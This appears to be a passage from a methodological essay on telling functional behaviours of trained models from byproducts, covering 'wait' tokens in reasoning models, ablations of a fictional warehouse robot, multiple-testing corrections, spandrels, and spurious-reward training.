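Even if the self-checking passages helped a lot under some conditions, that wouldn't show that reinforcement learning kept them because they helped. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reward training. R1-Zero did so more often, but solutions with these passages weren't necessarily more accurate. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models flawed reasoning and found that they could recover from it to some extent during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also traces self-reflection to pretraining.

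By contrast, *SRPO* (2025) reports little sign of checking early in reinforcement learning and a gradual rise afterwards. However, it counts words such as "but" and "maybe" as signs of checking, and these have many other uses. We would also expect a rise if training strengthened a habit the model already had.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed history, based on counts of the word "wait" in 120 models and checkpoints. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning started from a base model that almost never used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word still appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 such base models began to use it regularly after training on reasoning text from other models.

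So these models could improve greatly without "wait", but this doesn't show that the word would have been useless to them. If a model almost never writes it, training has almost nothing to strengthen, however useful the word might be.

Imitation and reward both made "wait" more common in OLMo-3, a model whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. The word appeared 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pretraining. It rose to 4.0 after a further stage whose data included worked reasoning, and then from 4.9 to about 12.4 during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also made the word more common in several other models that already used it, including MiMo-7B, where it rose from 5.0 to 6.6. The effect depends on the training method, since 400 steps of Kou and colleagues' own method made the word slightly less common in OLMo-3's base model. In another experiment,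 they taught a small model to write "wait" by having it imitate 512 correct solutions with sentences that opened with the word. Reinforcement learning then removed the word completely, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. However, because the solutions were correct, those sentences may not have been real checks, and the model may have learned only to write the word without checking its work.

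Kou and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 write "wait" more often in general or specifically in response to errors. They gave the model partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" soon followed in 47.1% of cases with an error and 19.9% of cases without one. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The larger increase after errors is some evidence that training favoured the word as a response to them. However, the test did not measure whether the model went on to correct the error.

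Checking may also help, or seem to help, simply because it makes the reasoning longer. A longer text gives the model more computation before it answers, just as walking in circles gave the Sokoban agent time to plan. A researcher could test this by replacing each check with the same amount of text that doesn't check anything. Blocking words such as "wait" can't separate the effect of length from the effect of checking, because it usually shortens the reasoning too. Many occurrences of "wait" may also be side effects of an earlier one. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* reports that inserting a single "wait" made another about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions.

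Kang and colleagues provide evidence against the idea that training favours the correction of finished answers. In the two models they compared, reinforcement learning made first answers 7.7 and 4.6 points more accurate, but increased the contribution of later reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. They also trained models to imitate solutions with different amounts of reflection. Models trained on solutions that continued to a sixth answer were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on solutions that stopped at the first, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. It made little difference whether the imitated reflections corrected an error or only confirmed the answer. Reflective text may teach models several ways of solving a problem. However, first answers also benefit from any checks the model makes before giving them, so these results don't rule out selection for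 that earlier checking.

### What outsiders don't know about training

For most of these models, researchers can't tell how closely the test resembles training. DeepSeek published R1-Zero's weights, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* could say only that the model's training problems came from "unknown sources". Nearly all the ablations used mathematics competitions. If a developer also trained its model on long programming tasks, where one early error can ruin everything that follows, checking might have increased reward mainly on those tasks. Mathematics problems would then be like the rich medium in which most yeast genes seem unnecessary. A benchmark can also resemble the training data too closely, in which case the model will more often be right the first time and have less to correct.

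The difficulty is greatest for closed models, whose developers publish neither the weights nor the training tasks. An outsider can measure how often such a model corrects itself on a public benchmark, but can't find out how often its first answers were wrong during training, how the reward treated long answers, or whether it first learned to check by imitation. Outsiders usually can't run earlier checkpoints either. Without this information, if removing self-checking doesn't lower a model's benchmark score, they can't tell whether the habit is a byproduct or something training strongly favoured on other tasks.

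Developers of open models also rarely release checkpoints from the middle of training, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro point out. Where they do, as with OLMo-3, a researcher can measure the benefit of checking when it spread. The version of OLMo-3 trained directly from its base model failed on about 48% of MATH-500 problems before reinforcement learning and 15% afterwards. If checking corrected the same share of failures throughout, its benefit would have been roughly three times as large at the start as at the end. The researcher could test this by stopping each checkpoint at its first answer on the training problems and reporting the loss in accuracy separately for right and wrong first answers. They could also repeat the middle stage of training without the worked reasoning to see whether reward alone brings the checks back.

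Kou and colleagues warn that each open series of checkpoints comes from a single training run. They studied reinforcement learning on English mathematics in models with at most 32 billion weights, so "wait" could develop differently in larger models or those trained on other tasks.

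## Deciding whether the behaviour has a function

Outsiders usually can't tell whether self-checking in reasoning models has a function, because developers publish too little of the training record. Someone with the whole record can get much further. The following example uses a fictional warehouse robot and made-up numbers.

### A robot that pauses at blind corners

The robot carries boxes between tall shelves. It pauses briefly before turning a blind corner, and these pauses lower its return by 0.02 points per episode. In 2% of training episodes, a vehicle crosses just as the robot reaches such a corner. The robot always avoids the vehicle if it has paused, but the vehicle hits it half the time if it hasn't, and a collision lowers its return by 5 points.

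The developers evaluate the robot in a warehouse without vehicles. A researcher builds a detector for stops near a blind corner and chooses "keep moving at the same speed" as the replacement action. In the evaluation, the ablated robot scores 0.02 points higher than the intact one, so stopping looks like a small waste of time.

The training configuration lists vehicles, so the researcher puts them back. When a vehicle crosses, removing the pause loses 2.5 points on average through collisions and saves 0.02 in time, which makes the conditional loss 2.48. With the training frequencies, the average loss is

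0.02 × 2.48 − 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.03

So the pause earned more in training than it cost. It would break even if vehicles crossed in 0.8% of episodes.

The researcher could still miss this. Without the pause, the robot collides in one training episode in a hundred, so the chance of no collision in 100 such episodes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If there are no collisions, every pair of runs would favour the ablated robot by exactly 0.02 points. A confidence interval calculated from these identical differences would have zero width and lie on the wrong side of zero.

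Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar problem with a learning algorithm that fails badly in about 5% of training runs. A researcher who does ten runs has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures, and would then overestimate the algorithm's average performance and underestimate how much it varies.

For an 80% chance of detecting an average loss L at the 5% level, the researcher needs about

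n = (2.8 σ / L)²

pairs of episodes, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. In ordinary training episodes, σ is about 0.5 and L is 0.03, so n is about 2,200. If the researcher sets the simulator to send a vehicle across in every episode, the mean difference is 2.48 and σ is 2.5. The formula then gives eight pairs, or about ten after allowing for the fact that the researcher has to estimate σ from so few.

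Ten pairs are enough to show that the pause helps when a vehicle crosses, but not to show reliably that it had a net benefit in training, where the benefit also had to outweigh the time lost in the other 98% of episodes. For a net benefit, the conditional loss must exceed 0.98 points, which means vehicles must hit the ablated robot in more than a fifth of crossings. Distinguishing 2.48 from 0.98 takes about 24 pairs, which is still about a hundredth of 2,200.

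These numbers depend on a normal approximation, which is rough when every difference is either −0.02 or 4.98. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) compares policies on matching tasks and seeds using McNemar's test, which is exact. The test excludes pairs in which both policies succeed or both fail, and checks whether the remaining pairs favour one policy more often than coin tosses would. If the intact robot never has a collision, the result is significant only if the ablated one has at least six. About 15 crossings give an 80% chance of seeing at least six.

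All these calculations also assume that the pairs are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), on evaluating industrial robots, points out that jobs within one run depend on the state left by earlier jobs. Counting them as independent would understate the uncertainty. Similarly, ten crossings at the same corner during one simulated shift may provide much less evidence than ten from separate runs with different layouts.

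So far the researcher has tested only the finished robot, which may have come to rely on the pause. They should repeat the test on a checkpoint from when pausing was becoming common. If vehicles were as frequent then, and removing the pause again loses about 2.5 points when one crosses, pausing was already increasing reward at that stage. The researcher could then conclude that training favoured the pause, although it has no function in the evaluation.

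### Testing forty conditions

Vehicles were an obvious thing to try. For a more puzzling behaviour, the researcher might have a list of 40 conditions, such as wet floors, heavy loads and dim lighting. Suppose the behaviour makes no difference in any of them. If the researcher tests each one at the 5% level, they should expect two false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

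1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 40 conditions, a result is significant only if its P value is below 0.05/40, or 0.00125, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%.

This makes it easier to miss a real loss. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a given loss at the 5% level has only about a 34% chance at the corrected level. The researcher needs about 2.1 times as many pairs to get back to 80%.

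That is usually practical in a simulator, but it may not be with physical robots. *AnyRank* (2026), which presents a method for ranking robot policies, notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of policies, so dividing the error rate among them greatly reduces the chance of detecting differences. Even a single comparison can require many trials. In some tests in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), two policies that differed by around 10% or less were indistinguishable after 641 trials when researchers scored only success or failure.

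Scores that measured partial progress generally distinguished policies sooner. For the warehouse robot, recording how close each vehicle came would probably reveal any effect of the pause after fewer crossings. But near misses don't reduce the robot's return, so they can't replace collisions in calculating what training favoured.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) tests each task at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tasks, because the corrected levels would be too strict. It acknowledges that this leaves the error rate across tasks uncontrolled. This is reasonable for readers who care about one particular task, but not for someone checking 40 conditions for a loss in any of them.

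*Measure First, Then Allocate* uses the Holm correction, which limits false alarms just as well as Bonferroni and misses fewer real effects. The researcher sorts the P values, multiplies the smallest by 40, the next by 39, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. For example:

| P value | Multiplied by | Result | Holm | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 40 | 0.016 | loss | loss |
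| 0.0011 | 39 | 0.043 | loss | loss |
| 0.0013 | 38 | 0.049 | loss | no verdict |
| 0.02 | 37 | 0.74 | no verdict | no verdict |

The correction works only if the researcher fixes the list of conditions before seeing the results. Someone who tries 200 conditions and reports the 40 most interesting has to correct for 200. Patterson and colleagues likewise warn against running an experiment without a hypothesis and then looking for a measure on which the favoured algorithm does best.

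Claiming that a behaviour matters in every condition requires less correction for multiple tests than claiming that it matters in at least one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) tests whether one policy beats another on all three of a set of tasks. It runs each test at the 1% level and adds the three error rates to get 3%. This is more cautious than necessary. If the policy is no better on one of the tasks, a wrong conclusion requires a false alarm on that task, and the chance of this is at most 1%. But if a researcher claims that a behaviour matters in at least one of 40 conditions, a false alarm in any of them can lead to a wrong conclusion.

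**Confirming the result with new seeds.** The condition with the largest measured loss needs a retest with new seeds, just as the worst of many starting states does, because that loss is probably an overestimate. Even if the ablation changes nothing, the largest of 40 independent estimates will be about 2.2 standard errors above zero on average. A later version of *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* discusses the same bias in choosing an algorithm's settings.

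Suppose the first round flags three conditions at the uncorrected 5% level, and two of them are false alarms. The researcher retests all three with new seeds and requires a P value below 0.05/3. The chance that at least one false alarm passes the retest is at most 3.3%. Retesting three conditions takes fewer runs than testing all 40 at the strict level, but it can't detect a real effect that the first round missed.

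**Reporting the size of the loss.** With millions of simulated episodes, a researcher can detect losses far too small to matter to anyone. Patterson and colleagues therefore suggest that a confidence interval for the difference may be preferable to a bare significance test. For an ablation, readers also need to know how common the condition was in training. If 12 of the 24 crossings ended in a collision, a report on the robot could say:

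- Vehicles crossed in 2% of training episodes.
- In those episodes, removing the pause lost 2.5 points (95% interval 1.4 to 3.6).
- In all other episodes, removing it gained 0.02 points.
- Averaged over training, the loss was 0.03 points (0.01 to 0.05).

### Five verdicts

The table separates what a behaviour did while it spread from what it does in the finished policy. "Benefit" means a gain in the training reward.

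| Verdict | While the behaviour spread | In the finished policy | What else the verdict needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured in training and still useful | Benefit in training conditions | Loss when removed, in evaluation or in use | Confirmation of both effects with new seeds |
| Favoured in training but idle in evaluation | Benefit in training conditions | No loss in evaluation, but a loss in training conditions | The condition that the evaluation lacks, and its frequency in training |
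| Useful only in conditions training never contained | No benefit found | Loss in a new condition | Records showing that training didn't include the condition |
| Favoured early and now idle | Benefit at early checkpoints | No loss, even in late training conditions | Records of what changed, such as old levels or opponents |
| Byproduct candidate | No benefit found | No loss found | A likely way to spread without a benefit, and the largest loss not excluded |

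A researcher can reach different conclusions about the same behaviour in different places. Suppose the robot also pauses at open corners, where it can see any vehicle in time. Vehicles cross there in another 2% of episodes, and the pauses lower the robot's score by another 0.02 points. As with blind corners, the pauses would improve the score overall only if removing them led to collisions in more than a fifth of crossings. If the ablated robot gets through 14 crossings without a collision, the researcher can rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 4%. Reaching the same conclusion with ordinary training episodes would take about 750 pairs.

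The pauses at open corners might then be a byproduct. But even after 60 crossings without a collision, the collision rate could be as high as 5%, so removing the pause could lose up to about 0.2 points per crossing. The evidence for a byproduct would be stronger if an agent trained from scratch without blind corners didn't pause at open ones.

If the researcher tests several conditions, they can calculate a 95% upper bound on the loss in each and report the largest bound. They don't need to correct it for the number of conditions, because it can be too low only if the bound for the condition with the largest true loss is too low, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

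### The objection that another condition can always be proposed

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) takes its title from the tapering spaces between the arches under the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome on rounded arches leaves such spaces. Artists filled these with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the pictures. *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (Gould, 1997) defines spandrels more generally as necessary byproducts of some other design decision.

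Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of assuming that every trait is an adaptation, even when their explanations fail. When one does, these biologists propose another or assume that one must exist. If they can't think of one, they blame their ignorance of how the organism lives. For example, Alfred Russel Wallace argued that every detail of a snail's shell could be adaptive because slight differences in sun, wind or vegetation might matter greatly to a snail.

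In one of their examples, a biologist placed a stuffed male near two mountain bluebird nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model, and to some extent their own mates, much more on the first occasion. The biologist concluded that males guard against rivals when a rival could still father the young. But the males might have learned that the model was harmless. Showing some males the model for the first time after the eggs were laid would have tested this.

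Other biologists later repeated the experiment with a related species and didn't find the effect. They kept the explanation and suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer in their species, making it too risky for a male to attack his own mate. Both results then counted as support for the theory.

Someone who ablates behaviours can easily do the same. If the robot's pause doesn't help on wet floors, they can suggest that it helps with heavy loads, or with heavy loads on wet floors. This is tempting because looking for another condition worked for most genes in the yeast screens. But if the researcher keeps looking without correcting for the number of tests, one of them will eventually show a loss by chance, and no behaviour could ever count as a byproduct.

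### How a training record can end the search

Gould and Lewontin said they would object much less if an adaptive explanation could, in principle, be rejected for lack of evidence. An explanation of a trained policy's behaviour can be rejected this way, because training lasts for a finite number of episodes and a condition that never occurred in any of them can't explain why training kept the behaviour. Researchers who train a policy in simulation can check whether a condition occurred, since they can "perfectly record all relevant information", as Patterson and colleagues put it.

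An objector could divide even a finite record into more conditions than anyone could test, such as episodes with a heavy load, a wet floor and a vehicle from the left. The researcher doesn't have to name these conditions if they can draw episodes at random from the period when the behaviour was spreading. A random sample tends to contain each condition in roughly its natural proportion, including conditions nobody has thought of.

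The average over such a sample limits what any subset can have contributed. Let B be the average benefit of the behaviour and c the most it costs per episode in the rest of training. If a subset makes up a share D of the episodes and the benefit within it is d, then

D · d ≤ B + c

because the rest of training can't have offset more than c. Suppose the researcher removes the pauses at open corners in 3,000 randomly chosen training episodes and sees no collisions. The collision rate is then at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence, so the pauses save at most 0.005 points and cost 0.02. B is at most −0.015. No subset of the training episodes, however the objector defines it, can have contributed more than 0.005 points.

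The pauses may still have a small benefit in some rare condition, but this shows that the benefit couldn't have made up for the harm they did elsewhere. A sceptic who proposes another condition has to explain how such a small benefit could have maintained such a harmful habit.

Stopping the search for a benefit also leaves unexplained why the behaviour spread. Gould and Lewontin list several alternatives to direct adaptation, and most have a counterpart in training. Genetic drift can make a harmless or slightly harmful variant common by chance, and chance in individual updates can likewise change which actions a policy prefers. Selection on one feature of an animal can change others that develop along with it, much as shared weights carry a habit from one kind of corner to another.

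Another of their alternatives complicates the first verdicts in the table. Land snails of the genus *Cerion* usually have white, thick, squat shells on rocky, windy coasts, but different populations have reached this form by different developmental routes. Gould and Lewontin see no point in asking why one island's route is better than another's. Similarly, if the robot's developers trained it ten times, some of the robots might pause at blind corners and others might swing wide to see round them. Collisions explain why each robot does something about blind corners, but which habit it has may depend only on chance events early in training.

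### A search that ended with a reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real search through training records. The company's language models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, especially when users had selected a "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so ChatGPT mentioned goblins almost 80 times as often per response with it as without it.

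OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher, in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

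Training therefore seems to have favoured the creatures in the Nerdy condition, and their appearance elsewhere looks like a byproduct. Someone who tested only ordinary conversations would have found no benefit from the creatures and could not have explained why they appeared. The comparison isn't an ablation, though. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and that may have raised their reward. To isolate the effect of the words, OpenAI could have replaced each "goblin" with a plainer word and rescored the output.

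### When the record is incomplete

Suppose the warehouse developers have lost the records for 1% of training episodes. If a collision was possible in all of those episodes, pausing could have saved up to 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 points per episode on average, which is more than the pauses lose. A gap of 0.4% would be enough to hide a condition where pausing saves as many points as it loses. So even a small gap in the records can keep developers from concluding that a behaviour is a byproduct, if the behaviour lowers the score only slightly and might prevent large losses.

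Published code doesn't always fill such gaps. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known comparison of two learning algorithms on a simulated running robot. The original code was public, but some of it used techniques the paper didn't mention, and it was unclear which of two versions of the environment the baseline algorithm had used. Their best attempt involved "significant guess work". They came close to the original results by picking the best 5 of 30 random seeds, though this doesn't show that the original researchers did so. A researcher who has to reconstruct training this way can still find that a behaviour was useful in the reconstruction, but has much less reason to say that it was useless throughout the original run.

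**Tasks and data from other models.** Developers may have one language model write training tasks for another. If they save every task, the record is still finite, and the researcher can sample from it at random. If they save only the instructions they gave the first model, the researcher has to generate new tasks and hope they resemble the old ones. This works badly if the developers have since changed or retired the first model, or if it adjusted its tasks to the second model's progress. The researcher can then complete the search only for the kinds of task they can recreate.

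Models can also learn habits from text that earlier models wrote. OpenAI found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data GPT-5.5 learned to imitate. Mentions rose again in that model, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. A record of GPT-5.5's own rewards might therefore not explain the habit. The researcher would also have to trace the data to the models that produced it and examine their rewards.

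**Behaviours from pretraining.** A language model has many habits before reinforcement learning starts. Several reasoning models, for example, already used the word "wait" by then. The pretraining text is also finite, but it is enormous, and the model learned from it to predict the next token, not to earn reward. A model may therefore have a habit only because the people who wrote the text had it.

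An inherited habit can also become more common during reinforcement learning without earning any extra reward. *Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards given at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the model reasoned by writing code in about 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training with uninformative rewards.

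*Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a safeguard in the training method that stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, training can push a token's probability from 2% only to 2.4%, but from 85% to 100%. Training could therefore strengthen whatever the model already does often, even if the rewards are random.

This explanation is disputed, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, treats the question as open. It describes two other explanations. The model may have seen the test during pretraining, since it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Or random rewards may do less harm to stronger models. The gains were small or absent in some other model families, and they largely vanished on a newer competition.

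Whichever explanation is right, a habit's rise during reinforcement learning is weak evidence that it spread because of its effect on reward. Interconnects also reports that code reasoning and accuracy rose together during training. Removing the code might therefore lower the model's score even if code reasoning spread for another reason. A better test is to repeat the reinforcement learning with random rewards. If the habit spreads just as much, its effect on reward can't be the main reason it spread in the original run. If it spreads much less, that effect probably contributed.

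The repeat has to start from the same checkpoint. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same saved answers and random rewards, in 16 matched pairs of runs, and the results still differed between the checkpoints. The outcome also depended on what each checkpoint had learned before, so logs of the reinforcement learning alone would not have explained it.
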